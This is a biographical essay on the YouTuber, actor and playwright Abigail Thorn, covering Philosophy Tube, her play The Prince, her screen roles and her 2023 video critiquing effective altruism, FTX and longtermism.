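# Abigail Thorn: philosophy graduate, creator of Philosophy Tube, actor and playwright

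## From a philosophy degree to staged video essays

Abigail Thorn is an English actor and playwright who has run the YouTube channel Philosophy Tube since 2013. She is known for her video essays, which are scripted videos that argue a thesis. She performs them with characters, sets and costumes. She also wrote and starred in the play *The Prince*, and in 2019 she read Shakespeare's complete works in a charity livestream.

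### Education

Thorn grew up in Northumberland and came to philosophy partly because she needed a third subject for her A-levels, the exams that English pupils sit before university. In a 2019 interview with the philosopher Cliff Sosis for What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?, she recalled that she had already chosen biology and chemistry when Howard Baker, who taught philosophy to a class of four at her school, invited her to join. He later suggested that she study it at university, but jointly with another subject, because philosophy alone would drive her mad.

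The University of St Andrews in Scotland offered Thorn a place in philosophy and theology if she got two As and a B. Then all four pupils got far lower marks than they had expected on one philosophy paper. Baker asked Thorn how hard the paper had seemed, believed her and pressed the exam board for a re-mark. The board found a problem with the marker and raised the whole class by two grades.

She dropped theology in the first week of her second year and continued with philosophy alone, taking some classics, ancient history and astrophysics on the side. In 2015 she graduated top of her year with a Scottish MA, a four-year first degree. She also acted in student plays and did stand-up comedy. Her stand-up had a style she owed to the comedian Stewart Lee, in which she adopted a right-wing point of view she didn't hold and pushed it to extremes. She later gave up stand-up, but used a similar technique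 for the villains in her videos.

Midway through her philosophy degree, Thorn realised that she could give up philosophy but not acting. After a year out, she trained at East 15 Acting School and finished an MA in acting there in 2017.

### How the channel began, and who paid for it

The government tripled university tuition fees in England in 2012. Thorn was in the last year of students to pay the old rate, and she thought it unfair that later students would pay so much more. In 2013 she applied for a summer internship at the satirical magazine *Private Eye* and was rejected, which left her with two empty months. She decided to use them to share her education for free. She first planned to record the lectures and upload them, but St Andrews would not allow it, so she explained the material on camera herself, starting in May 2013 with Descartes and "I think, therefore I am".

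The early episodes follow an undergraduate syllabus fairly closely. TheTVDB, an online episode database, lists introductions to Kant, Hume on miracles, Berkeley's denial of the physical world and the Frege–Geach problem, a technical objection to the view that moral statements express attitudes and have no truth value. Thorn also used popular culture to introduce philosophical questions. One video discusses how a statement about Batman can be true when Batman does not exist, and whether logic needs a third value besides true and false for such statements.

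Thorn was making political videos well before she began using costumes. As a teenager she keenly followed the New Atheists, the group of writers around Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, until Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* put her off with its defence of American foreign policy. Around the same time, two women she knew told her how a male friend behaved towards women when she wasn't there. She concluded that she could not learn everything from people like herself, and started watching the feminist YouTubers whom her favourite atheists were attacking. By 2016 she was making videos on Marx, race and gender, and in 2017 she released a four-part series on liberalism. She followed it with a long video on the theory and practice of antifascist action, which was still one of the two she was proudest of when she spoke to Sosis.

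By 2019 Thorn's main income came from Patreon, where viewers pay creators regularly, with YouTube advertising as a supplement. Just before drama school, she told her audience that every actor has two jobs and asked them to make the channel her second one. Pledges had doubled by the next morning. She kept publishing throughout her acting course, which she said advertising alone would never have allowed.

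Thorn had less success with universities. In her final year she wrote to every major one in Britain asking for sponsorship, and many did not seem to know what YouTube was. St Andrews agreed to pay her to carry its branding, but after she published the first video and sent an invoice, its legal department denied that any agreement existed. A few years later a marketing agency offered her £2,500 to promote another university. She did not name it to Sosis, but her own description of the video, reproduced on TheTVDB, identifies it as SOAS, University of London. She made the advertisement, then published a second video about the university's striking cleaners, its underpaid teachers and the £9,000 a year it charged students while it hired YouTubers. She gave the fee to the student union. She says almost no brand has approached her since.

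The exception is Nebula, a subscription streaming service for online creators that Thorn co-owns. It also carries her videos and paid for *The Prince*. In *Abigail Thorn of Philosophy Tube is Bringing Parasocial Obsession to the Stage* (Current Affairs, 2026), she told the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, that Nebula was the only brand she had ever let sponsor her, presumably not counting the SOAS video. Support from patrons and Nebula has let her spend weeks or months on a single video and cover subjects an advertiser might avoid. She still depends on patrons, who can leave, but this arrangement rewards keeping a loyal audience more than chasing a large one.

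### The change of 2018

By early 2018 Thorn felt she was in a rut. In June she went to VidCon, a convention for people who make online video, and came back wanting to try new things. That was her explanation in 2019. In The Latch's *From YouTube to Hollywood* (2024) she gave other, broadly consistent causes. She had just left drama school with many ideas, and had ended a relationship with an abusive partner who, she said, had stifled both her creativity and the channel. She had also been watching Natalie Wynn, who makes video essays as ContraPoints.

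Thorn particularly remembered an early Wynn video modelled on *Rhinoceros*, Eugène Ionesco's play in which the people of a town turn into rhinoceroses one after another. She credited Lindsay Ellis and others with inventing the video essay and Wynn with reinventing it. VidCon seems to have prompted Thorn's move to staged video essays, and ContraPoints gave her a working example of a YouTube argument built like a play, which she was well placed to learn from as a newly trained actor.

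The first result was a video on Elon Musk, which set him against the philosopher Slavoj Žižek in what Thorn billed as a war for "ironic counterculture". She risked her own money to hire a studio instead of filming in her bedroom, and set out to make art rather than give lectures. She calls the video the start of "Season 2". She told The Latch that her earlier episodes had been summaries of academic texts.

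Her productions quickly became more elaborate. For a video on witchcraft, gender and Marxism, she had a costume made, commissioned an original score, travelled to Oxford for research and filmed outdoors by firelight. In a video on Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, she sang a song from the musical *Hadestown* with new lyrics about him. Her video on suicide and mental health drew on her own history and was the hardest to write. In mid-2019 she was still getting at least one email a day from someone who said it had saved their life.

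Thorn also added characters, most of them villains. In *Food, Beauty, Mind* she plays Kelly Slaughter, the head of a technology company, who gives a speech about making an employee work through her maternity leave. Thorn explains a concept, then has a character argue a position that the concept can show to be wrong, and leaves the viewer to work out how. The obvious weakness is that an opponent she has written herself is easier to beat than a real one. Her defence comes from acting. Villains think they are heroes, so she has to play them without judgement and find out how their position looks from the inside. That helps her performance, but each video has to be checked to see whether the script also gives the villain the best available argument.

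The channel kept growing at a similar pace after Thorn adopted the new style. She marked 25,000 subscribers in April 2015 and 200,000 in June 2018, and Xtra's *The world according to Abigail Thorn* put the figure at more than 828,000 in January 2021. On those numbers, the audience doubled about every thirteen months before the change and about every fifteen months after it. This agrees with her own view that the channel grew steadily rather than overnight. Growth may well have slowed sooner had she kept lecturing from her bedroom, but the figures can't show whether it would have.

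### Two works in which the form does the arguing

*Men. Abuse. Trauma.*, released in July 2019, is about men and mental health and draws on Thorn's experience of abuse. The 35-minute video has no cuts. Thorn memorised the whole script and used the second of two takes. She changes costume once, while the camera pans slowly across the room. Both the writing and the staging refer to Jean-Paul Sartre's *No Exit*, a 1944 play in which three dead people discover that hell is being trapped together in a drawing room.

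Thorn's long take shuts the viewer in with the speaker, just as Sartre's characters are shut in with each other. Cuts normally let a performer start again and give the audience a rest, and a viewer who expects a cut can keep a painful subject at a distance. A lecture could have stated that trauma is hard to get away from, but the viewer would have agreed and moved on. Emily St. James, reviewing the video for Vox, found its form "inseparable from content" and called it one of the best TV episodes of the year.

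Some male viewers took Thorn as a model of what a man could be. She told Insider in 2021 that such praise had always felt as if it were about someone else. She had come out as a trans woman on 30 January that year, in a short public statement and a staged work, *Identity: A Trans Coming Out Story*. The actor Rhys Tees plays the presenter the audience knew, until Thorn appears as herself. The casting implies that the familiar host was a part Thorn had been playing. Gwendolyn Ann Smith, a columnist for the *Bay Area Reporter*, read the video similarly, as showing that transition reveals a truth already there.

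Thorn told Xtra that she needs to understand things intellectually before she jumps in, and that she had studied trans writers including Julia Serano, Juno Roche and Talia Mae Bettcher. The feminist writer Audre Lorde directly influenced the video. Thorn had come out to family and close friends long before, but waited to go public until she knew what she wanted to say about it as an artist. She left her older videos online because she thought they had educational and artistic value and saw nothing in them to be ashamed of. The channel passed a million subscribers later in 2021.

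### BreadTube

Journalists and academics often class Philosophy Tube as part of BreadTube, a loose label for left-wing YouTube essayists and their shared audience. The name alludes to *The Conquest of Bread*, by the anarchist Peter Kropotkin. According to Politics/Letters' *On BreadTube*, the name became attached to these channels in April 2018, when a moderator of a Reddit forum for admirers of Noam Chomsky opened a forum for left-wing video essays.

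In *YouTube as Praxis?*, a 2020 article in the journal tripleC, Kuznetsov and Ismangil counted Thorn's channel among the four largest in the group, with ContraPoints, Hbomberguy and Shaun. They sorted the videos into two kinds. A response video rebuts a right-wing claim, while an explanatory video, Thorn's usual kind, explores a whole theme. They also borrowed the journalist Kevin Roose's idea of "algorithmic hijacking", in which left-wing creators cover the same topics as far-right creators so that YouTube recommends their videos to the same people. Patreon is also part of their argument, because creators who live on voluntary donations can discuss what they like and leave the videos free for everyone else.

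The example from Thorn is *Climate Grief*, in which she plays a futuristic priest who delivers the eulogy at a funeral for Earth, and a travelling salesman who preaches responsibility and rational debate while finding fault with everybody else. Thorn argues, roughly, that climate change is many problems at once, a "hyperobject" in the philosopher Timothy Morton's term, so there is more than one way of denying it. She says people on the left who wait for technology to fix everything are in denial too. She accepts that the remaining sense of powerlessness is real, but says people can still take smaller actions, such as joining a union or listening to indigenous philosophies. She ends with the Greek root of "apocalypse", which means a revealing of knowledge, and asks what the good parts of this world were.

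Kuznetsov and Ismangil concluded that BreadTube is a catalyst that prepares its audience for socialism without organising anyone. They support this with close readings of three videos and a map of the other Reddit forums BreadTube's commenters used. Neither can show that a video changed a viewer's mind, since people who comment on a left-wing forum may have been left-wing already. Kuznetsov and Ismangil themselves wrote that the political impact was yet to be seen.

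Thorn told Sosis that some of her favourite moments were messages from people who had left the alt-right after watching her and Shaun, but she has never thought such messages added up to a political strategy. Looking back in Current Affairs, she said the talk of BreadTube deradicalising the alt-right had flattered her and left her somewhat sceptical. A video can change a person's life, she said, but watching videos is no "substitute for material change". Others have gone further and disowned the label, and in *What Is Left of BreadTube?*, Liedtke (2025) asked what remained of the scene.

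### Critics, and the channel now

Reviewers have praised the videos. Shannon Strucci wrote in *Sight and Sound* that they vary tremendously in tone but are always well researched and inventive, and Dan Schindel of Hyperallergic called *Men. Abuse. Trauma.* a "riveting half-hour". These reviewers are mostly cultural critics, and their praise is more about craft than whether the philosophy is right. Sosis was blunter, telling Thorn that when he first came across her work he had wondered what qualified her to teach philosophy. She answered that "teaching philosophy" was a bit of a headline, a good hook for something more diverse. She has since said that she never claimed to be a philosopher and that the channel could never replace a degree, a more modest position than the promise of 2013.

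By 2026 Philosophy Tube had about 1.67 million subscribers and more than 130 million views. Thorn released new episodes most weeks in the early years, but she published four videos in 2024, the longest of them 71 minutes, and eight in 2025. The first two videos of 2025 were about Friedrich Nietzsche. *Was Nietzsche Woke?* places him in his own time, and *Was Nietzsche MAGA?*, released two weeks later, applies his idea of the will to power to Donald Trump's movement. A third video in March applied the lessons of both to her own nihilism through a video game. Episode Calendar's *Philosophy Tube* also lists a long study of Thomas Jefferson's views on American Indians, with Jefferson voiced by the *Star Trek* actor Jonathan Frakes, and videos on falling birth rates and the ethics of having children. The next entry on TheTVDB is about conversion therapy and why it has been so hard to ban.

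In June 2025 Thorn released *The Problem with Video Essays*, a 32-minute video that tests the limits of the format on one book and discusses the surveyors' grid that divided up the early United States. Some months later she told Robinson that when she adapts a book for the screen, something is lost and something else is added, "namely me and my personality and my perspective". Robinson raised the complaint of an imaginary old don that entertainment devalues ideas. She replied that entertainment can bring people into education and is worth having for its own sake, and asked why a mother in the Midwest shouldn't have opinions about Shakespeare and Schopenhauer.

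She has also begun to return to simpler staging. Of her recent videos, she told Robinson she was most proud of a monologue on social media and democracy, probably the one TheTVDB lists as *TikTok Vs Democracy* (October 2024). Thorn climbs through the set with a microphone for about half an hour, in one take.

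## The Prince and her work as an actor

### The Shakespeare livestream

In August 2019, Thorn read Shakespeare's complete works live on the streaming site Twitch to raise money for the Samaritans. The charity runs a British telephone helpline for people in distress, and Thorn said it had saved her life when she was considering suicide. She took the idea from Hbomberguy, who had raised £278,000 for a transgender charity that January by streaming a video game. She chose Shakespeare because of a remark she attributed to the actor Judi Dench, that his work features every human emotion.

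The stream ran from Friday 23 August to Tuesday 27 August. James Hale (2019), reporting for Tubefilter during the stream, expected it to last about 96 hours. Thorn stopped each day to sleep for a few hours. Friends and strangers joined by voice chat to read parts. Mara Wilson, who acted in *Mrs. Doubtfire*, read Lady Macbeth, and the competitive gamer Dominique "SonicFox" McLean read Hector in *Troilus and Cressida*.

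Thorn had expected her Shakespeare fundraiser to bring in between $2,000 and $5,000. More than 175,000 people watched, and it raised £109,447.54 after currency fees. The Royal Shakespeare Company praised her for it. Her video essay audience was evidently willing to watch Shakespeare too, at least for charity.

### How *The Prince* works

By then Thorn had begun a Shakespeare play of her own, *The Prince*. She started drafting it at drama school because she wanted to write scenes in verse and explore the character of Henry Percy, the young soldier known as Hotspur.

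In Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 1*, Hotspur is a model of manhood, and the king wishes Hotspur were his heir instead of the idle Prince Hal. Hotspur then joins a rebellion against the king, and Hal proves himself by killing Hotspur in battle. Thorn's *The Prince* keeps the rebellion and the duel but cuts Falstaff, the fat old knight who is the best-known character in Shakespeare's play. In Thorn's version, Hal is gay and secretly in love with Hotspur. Thorn herself played Hotspur, who is a trans woman but doesn't know it yet.

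She also adds Sam and Jen, two trans women from the present day who are stuck inside Shakespeare's plays, which repeat endlessly. Sam has a magical map, stolen from Prospero in *The Tempest*, that shows an exit at the end of *Henry IV, Part 1*. To reach it, they must pass as messengers and other minor characters and speak in iambic pentameter, the ten-syllable line of most Shakespearean verse. Sam wants to avoid attention, but Jen, who is from Suffolk and hates Shakespeare, keeps talking to the other characters in ordinary English.

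Menzel (2025) showed in *"All the World's a Stage", still*, a close reading for the German Shakespeare Society's online journal, that this clash of languages drives the plot. Thorn mixes Shakespeare's lines with her own imitation verse so smoothly that few listeners could tell them apart. In the opening scene, the king praises Hotspur in Shakespeare's words. Thorn interrupts his speech with a new exchange on the battlefield, where Hotspur asks a breathless Hal whether he is a man and sends him back to his tent on the grounds that women are no use in a fight.

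Later Jen asks Hotspur whether she speaks in verse because she thinks that way, or thinks that way because she was taught to speak in verse. The question could have come from a Philosophy Tube script. Hotspur tries to answer in prose and can barely manage it. The scene draws on the theory that language helps to make the social world people live in. Thorn would name the theory in a video, but here she lets the audience hear it in the actor's struggle to stop speaking in metre.

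Modern English then spreads through the cast. Two rebels stop plotting to ask why there is a hereditary monarchy and whether a peaceful foreign policy might work better. Hotspur's wife, Lady Kate, gets angry about how little a medieval woman is allowed to do. The story strays so far from Shakespeare's that the set malfunctions and everyone lands in *Hamlet*, where Thorn, as Hotspur, has to play the prince. Menzel argued that Hamlet's soliloquies, including "To be, or not to be", express an alienation that many trans people recognise and that nothing in *Henry IV, Part 1* could convey.

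Back in the right play, the exit opens during the last battle. Sam runs through it, but Hotspur refuses to go and Jen stays behind to help her. Hal kills Hotspur, as he does in Shakespeare. When the play starts again, the characters no longer keep to their lines. The king and Hotspur's father tell their children they love them unconditionally, and Jen leads the others out. In the final scene, in modern Brighton, Hotspur appears in women's clothes for the first time. Sam, who spent longest looking for the way out, declines lunch with the others and leaves alone.

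### Stoppard's influence and Thorn's own account

The obvious model for *The Prince* is Tom Stoppard's *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* (1966), in which two minor characters from *Hamlet* slowly grasp that they are in a story they can't change. Thorn acknowledged the influence in her programme notes. According to The Reviews Hub, she described her play as "Rosencrantz and Guildenstern are Deadnamed", a pun on the practice of calling trans people by names they have given up. For Menzel, the main difference is that Stoppard's pair live in a closed world, while Thorn's characters meet two people from outside theirs who can tell them that other lives are possible.

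With help from the dramaturg Donnacadh O'Briain, Thorn rewrote the early draft after she realised she was trans. In PinkNews' *YouTuber and playwright Abigail Thorn explains* (2022), she said she had long disguised herself on Philosophy Tube, changing her clothes at the studio and lowering her voice, and that she developed the play's queer themes in the same period. She was interested in playing one role while really being another. But she said the play was about "characters who are trapped for all sorts of reasons" and wasn't really a queer play. In a statement in Theatre Weekly, she called it a show about being trapped in bad relationships, including the one a person has with herself.

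Much of the play fits that broader description. Lady Kate is trapped by her marriage and the century she lives in, and the king sees his son only as an heir. But Thorn's published script also requires trans women to play Hotspur, Jen and Sam in every production, and rules out an all-white cast, so she clearly didn't regard transition as just one example among many. Thorn also told PinkNews that when someone transitions, everyone around them has to transition as well. This connects the two accounts better, and would explain why she gives the fathers and the wife changes of their own.

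### Production, reviews and awards

Natasha Rickman directed the first production at Southwark Playhouse, an Off West End theatre in London. After four days of previews, it ran from 19 September to 8 October 2022, with the audience seated on all sides. Most of the eight actors were trans. Thorn stayed out of the casting because she had a conflict of interest.

New subscriptions had covered Nebula's costs before opening night. Nebula released a filmed version on 16 February 2023, combining two performances with close-ups shot in an empty theatre. The Prince was the only play on the service when Menzel looked.

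*The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph*, *The Stage* and BroadwayWorld all gave *The Prince* three stars out of five. Kate Wyver of *The Guardian* found it "ambitious if slightly feverish" and enjoyed how Thorn used Shakespeare's language about identity, but found the mechanics of the plot confusing. Claire Allfree of the *Telegraph* considered the play a natural, though untidy, extension of Shakespeare's own games with gender and performance. Frey Kwa Hawking of *The Stage* praised its several trans characters and the "brittle, uneasy energy" of Thorn's Hotspur, but thought the play was too wordy and didn't explore Hotspur's marriage enough.

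The most common complaint was about the framing story. In BroadwayWorld's *THE PRINCE, Southwark Playhouse* (2022), Cindy Marcolina admired how Thorn stays faithful to the original while treating it irreverently, and thought this worked for about three-quarters of the evening. But she kept waiting to learn why Jen and Sam were trapped, and never found out. A reviewer for The Spy in the Stalls, who also gave the play three stars, thought it lacked an antagonist and found the conclusion flat.

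Thorn could defend leaving the trap unexplained, since nobody gets an explanation for the role they are born into. Oliver Pattrick made a more damaging criticism in The Reviews Hub. He thought the science fiction forced Hotspur into a "lightning-fast coming out", with too little time to discover that she is a woman. The ending depends on that discovery, and a backstory for the map wouldn't give her more time to make it. Pattrick also found the central metaphor facile, because the idea that people perform their genders is already so familiar, and he wanted another rewrite.

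Some critics were warmer. In the WhatsOnStage review *The Prince at Southwark Playhouse*, Harrison (2022) thought the play was funny and explored gender and identity with sophistication. The site All That Dazzles called it "an absolute revelation" in an extract on Show-Score's *The Prince (London)*.

The play did better at awards, winning best new production of a play at the 2022 BroadwayWorld UK awards. Thorn also won best leading performer in a play, and Mary Malone won best supporting performer as Jen. Readers vote for those awards, which helps a writer with more than a million subscribers. The organisers of the Off West End Theatre Awards also gave Thorn a special prize, citing her videos and the livestream as well as the play, and called her "a pioneer for trans rights". In 2021 she had turned down a British LGBT Award nomination because she objected to the sponsors.

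Small companies have since staged the play. The Seed Theatre gave three performances in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2024, and the Lace Market Theatre in Nottingham gave seven in July 2025. Harvey (2025), in *Theatre Review*, recommended the Nottingham production to anyone who thought Shakespeare could do with more queerness and chaos. Kitchener-Waterloo Little Theatre, a volunteer company in Ontario, staged the Canadian premiere in early 2026. It advertised the play in its event listing (2026) as "full of swords, lesbians, and disappointed parents" and sold out all nine performances.

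### Other acting and writing

Thorn's interest in soldierly men goes beyond Hotspur. In February 2021 she joined November Kelly and a co-host known as Devon on *Kill James Bond!*, a podcast that reviewed the Bond films from a socialist and feminist point of view before moving on to other spy series. She told Insider that Bond stood for a "British sort of military masculinity", and that she and Kelly had both been army cadets as children. The podcast reached first place in Chartable's ranking of British film review podcasts.

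Thorn's first acting work for other people was as a voice actor. In 2020 she and Stephanie Willis narrated the audiobook of *Axiom's End*, a science fiction novel by Lindsay Ellis, and they shared a nomination for an Audie, an American audiobook award. On television she played Iona in four episodes of the BBC comedy *Ladhood* in 2021 and 2022. She then played Jess in six episodes of *Django* (2023), a ten-part remake of the 1966 western. This is still her largest television part by number of episodes. She told Crosara (2022), in *Abigail Thorn: Trans folks have unique perspectives on the world*, that she was openly trans on set.

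Thorn performed in two video games released in the same year. She voiced Nora in *Harmony: The Fall of Reverie* and provided the voice and movements of Nocturne, a trans character in *Baldur's Gate 3*. Nocturne is a secondary character whom many players could miss, but Sarah Guinevere Smit of Rock Paper Shotgun singled her out for praise, especially her diary entries, which players can find in the game.

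In 2024, Thorn had smaller parts in much bigger series. She played Ensign Eurus in two episodes of the *Star Wars* series *The Acolyte*, and that August she appeared in one episode of *House of the Dragon*, HBO's prequel to *Game of Thrones*, as Admiral Sharako Lohar. Lohar is a pirate commander who has several wives and brings a fleet to one side of a civil war.

Lohar made her second and last appearance in the first episode of the third season, in June 2026. She abandons her allies in the middle of a sea battle to hunt down an old enemy, Lord Corlys Velaryon, and after he falls into the sea his son kills her. "She's just a woman who kills people," Thorn said in Out's *'House of the Dragon' star Abigail Thorn reflects* (2026). She found the death scene, which involved up to twenty stranglings a day, emotionally hard to film, but was delighted to have been trusted with a whole arc on such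 a large show. *This House of the Dragon character's death* (2026), on the fan site Winter Is Coming, compared Lohar's last stand to a famous exit from *Game of Thrones*.

She has continued to write parts for herself. In *Dracula's Ex-Girlfriend*, a short film that Nebula released in September 2024, Thorn and Morgana Ignis play two of the vampire's former partners, who meet for dinner. Thorn developed it from a stage version of *Dracula* that she abandoned because of the Covid lockdowns. In that version the Count would have been a powerful, abusive man who exploits other people's insecurities, so the film returns to the subject of *Men. Abuse. Trauma.*, with the abuser's victims comparing their experiences. Thorn also played Val in another 2024 short, *IDENTITEAZE*.

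In 2026 she returned to the stage as Sophie in *Blink*, presumably Phil Porter's two-character play of that name. If so, it is her largest role in a work she didn't write. Her other credits that year include Naomi in the film *Again Again* and a train conductor in *Yu-Gi-Oh!: The Abridged Series*, an online parody of a Japanese cartoon.

In the 2021 interview with Insider, before *Django*, Thorn said she already had an idea for the final episode of Philosophy Tube and that the channel's future depended on what acting roles she got. Most of her television roles since then have lasted an episode or two, and she has kept making videos between them.

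## Her argument about effective altruism and longtermism

On 24 February 2023, eight days after Nebula released the film of *The Prince*, Thorn published *The Rich Have Their Own Ethics: Effective Altruism & the Crypto Crash*. The video lasts about 40 minutes and is about what the collapse of the cryptocurrency company FTX meant for effective altruism, a charitable movement that had taken its money. Thorn commented under the video that she had tried to keep it "even-handed and educational". This account is based on the video's chapter headings and on viewers' summaries and quotations, most of them from the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion board. Several people there were surprised at how little unfairness they found, though they had every reason to notice it.

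### What effective altruism is

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it about a decade before the video. They took much of their inspiration from Peter Singer, who argues that our duty to help people does not stop at national borders.

Thorn opens by describing a consulting job at a banking conference, where she told the bankers to resign. Viewers' comments suggest that the job was real and that she was never paid for it. She imagines another version of herself in a parallel universe: "she doesn't have any integrity, but she does own a house". She then compares giving to a trans healthcare fundraiser with giving to a charity that distributes medicine for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. An effective altruist would ask what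 the same money achieves in each place. One forum member thought the example came close to implying that the movement opposes LGBT causes. The theory doesn't imply such hostility, but it does mean that donors should judge a cause close to their hearts by the same standard as any other.

She also told her viewers that they were not so different from the typical effective altruist. She had a point, since more than 70% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey placed themselves on the left or centre left.

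The movement's best-known idea at the time was earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. The forum post *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"* praised Thorn for explaining the idea accurately, which its writer thought journalists seldom did.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to take that advice. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary, traces the connection to 2012, when MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to earn to give. Bankman-Fried later ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. MacAskill was an adviser to its charitable arm, the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to his Centre for Effective Altruism. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022.

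Thorn accused the movement's leaders of ignoring their critics and what was happening in their own community, though she did not argue that the philosophy had caused the crash. She quoted Carla Zoe Cremer, who had called for more democracy inside effective altruist organisations, protection for whistle-blowers, and checks on those in charge. Near the end Thorn added that the movement's desire for influence may have made it easy for people like Bankman-Fried to exploit.

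One forum member took her to be suggesting that earning to give leads to disasters like FTX, and objected that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, tells people not to take harmful jobs even if they expect their donations to outweigh the harm. MacAskill had defended the movement in similar terms after the crash, saying in a statement quoted by the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning.

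Both replies show that the movement did not recommend fraud, but Thorn's charge was that its leaders didn't listen. A rule against harmful careers does little good if nobody checks whether a major donor follows it. Crary cited a Semafor report that effective altruists had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018, four years before the collapse. The report supports Thorn's charge, though doubts about his conduct don't prove that anyone knew of a fraud.

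### Longtermism and its two books

The longest chapter of the video is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do now may determine whether they ever live. They therefore worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

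Thorn discussed two books on the subject, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's bestseller *What We Owe the Future* (2022). She preferred Ord's and thought MacAskill's treatment of the risks from AI was thin. Forum members largely agreed with her, although one found *The Precipice* drier.

They were less happy with her complaint that *What We Owe the Future* had almost nothing on reproductive rights. She said a book about duties to people not yet born should start with a warning in enormous type: "Do not use this book to criminalize abortion!" *Some Reflections* answered with a passage from the middle of the book, where MacAskill calls having children a deeply personal choice and writes, "I certainly don't think that the government should restrict people's reproductive rights". Its writer thought it needlessly antagonistic to attack him for not stating the right view more prominently.

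A commenter under the post made a stronger case for Thorn than she seems to have made. MacAskill holds that an extra person with a good life makes the world better. If so, something of value is lost whenever people decide against having a child, and his support for abortion rights has to rest on other considerations, which a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh. The commenter found MacAskill's passage on abortion disconnected from the surrounding reasoning, as if he wanted to reassure left-wing readers and move on. Thorn was wrong if she meant that he had ignored abortion, but he does owe readers an explanation of how the two views fit together.

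Thorn also introduced the non-identity problem with the example of a bus journey. Even a small act can change when people meet and conceive, and therefore which children are born. This makes it hard to say that the act harmed those children, since they would not have existed without it. One viewer objected that staying off the bus also changes who is born, so the two responsibilities cancel out. That objection works for bus journeys, because nobody can predict their distant effects, but not for acts like burning coal, where we know roughly what kind of world later people will get, whoever they are.

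### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Longtermists often compare actions by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, so by this measure it is better than saving four people for certain.

Thorn's objection was Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff appears to compel an absurd choice. In her comic version, the payoff is preventing the birth of "Super Hitler", who would doom the future. She put the chance at one in a trillion and the number of future lives at more than a trillion. With exactly a trillion lives at stake, the sum is

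1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 lives = 1 expected life.

In expected value, then, doing what the mugger asks is as good as saving one person for certain. If the victim still hesitates, the mugger can claim, without any new evidence, that a thousand trillion lives are at stake, which raises the expected value to a thousand lives.

*Some Reflections* replied that the comparison was unfair because existential risk is much larger than that. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, which is high enough to take seriously without a trick. If a trillion future lives depend on avoiding it, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves ten billion expected lives.

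A commenter answered that this was the wrong probability, because the worry about longtermism concerns the small chance that humanity will spread across the galaxy and fill it with digital minds. The figure used in the discussion for such a future was 10^42 lives. Even if its probability is one in a trillion, it contributes 10^30 expected lives, while a future of a trillion people can contribute no more than 10^12. Nearly all the expected value then comes from a scenario that almost certainly won't happen.

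The commenter added that a high risk of extinction makes this worse, because it lowers the chance of reaching such a future. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have about one chance in two million of lasting another 8,000 years. Ord would not expect it to recur, since he thinks the present is unusually dangerous, but his case then depends on the danger passing.

The post's writer accepted much of this but thought that most work on existential risk depends on a future of only about a trillion people, and that a population of ten billion would reach that total in 800 years. The figure should be 8,000 years, because at ten billion people per 80-year lifetime, a trillion people take 100 lifetimes. That is longer than recorded history, but still not an absurd hope for a species about 300,000 years old.

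The mugging is a stronger objection to some forms of longtermism than to others. Weak longtermism treats the long-run future as one important priority among others, and the claim that extinction would be very bad is enough to support it. Strong longtermism makes the long-run future the overriding priority, and the argument for it usually needs the huge numbers. Crary pointed out that MacAskill defends the weak view in *What We Owe the Future* and the strong one in an academic paper with Hilary Greaves. Thorn's objection is therefore stronger against the paper than against the book she was reviewing.

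Another commenter raised a doubt that affects both views. Even if the future is huge and the danger is real, a donor still needs a reason to think a particular donation will help. Spreading democracy might make a country less stable, and research on AI risk might hasten what it is meant to prevent. Calculating that a donation would have a huge effect doesn't help if nobody knows whether the effect would be good or bad.

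### How to change the world

In her last chapter, Thorn turned to measurability bias, the tendency to prefer actions with measurable results over actions that may do more good. She said effective altruists favour small, short-term projects that don't address the root causes of a problem, and that some of these projects fade or later do harm. She concluded that "it is by no means settled what 'effective' actually means". She credited Singer with discussing the problem in *The Most Good You Can Do*, but said MacAskill puts it aside.

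Thorn's example was the YouTuber MrBeast, who had recently paid for 1,000 people to have operations that restored their sight. She did not call him an effective altruist, and she understood why someone would celebrate the result. But she complained that neither he nor an effective altruist who admired him would go on to ask how to change the world that had left those people blind.

The bias is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the same money buys either 1,000 operations or a campaign for free eye surgery that has a 5% chance of getting 100,000 people treated. The campaign's expected result is 5,000 operations, so a donor who trusts expected value should choose it. But the 5% is a guess, and one campaign's success or failure won't show whether it was a good one. A donor who insists on evidence will therefore pay for the 1,000 operations, because those patients can be counted.

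*Some Reflections* takes Thorn to be describing the movement's early years. In 2019 only 28–32% of its most engaged members were clearly working on short-term, easily measured projects. However, around 70% of the funding still went to near-term work, so her description fits the movement's funding better than its members' work. Near-term work can also be large in scale. Some of the funding went to groups such as the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works on government policy. The writer also checked her source for the claim about long-term harm and found that it described how such harm could happen but gave no example of it happening.

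This argument is in some tension with the mugging. Thorn accused effective altruists of focusing too much on what they can measure, and also of following calculations about futures nobody can measure. Both criticisms can be true of a movement that includes people who buy medicine and people who study human extinction, but both can rarely be true of the same person.

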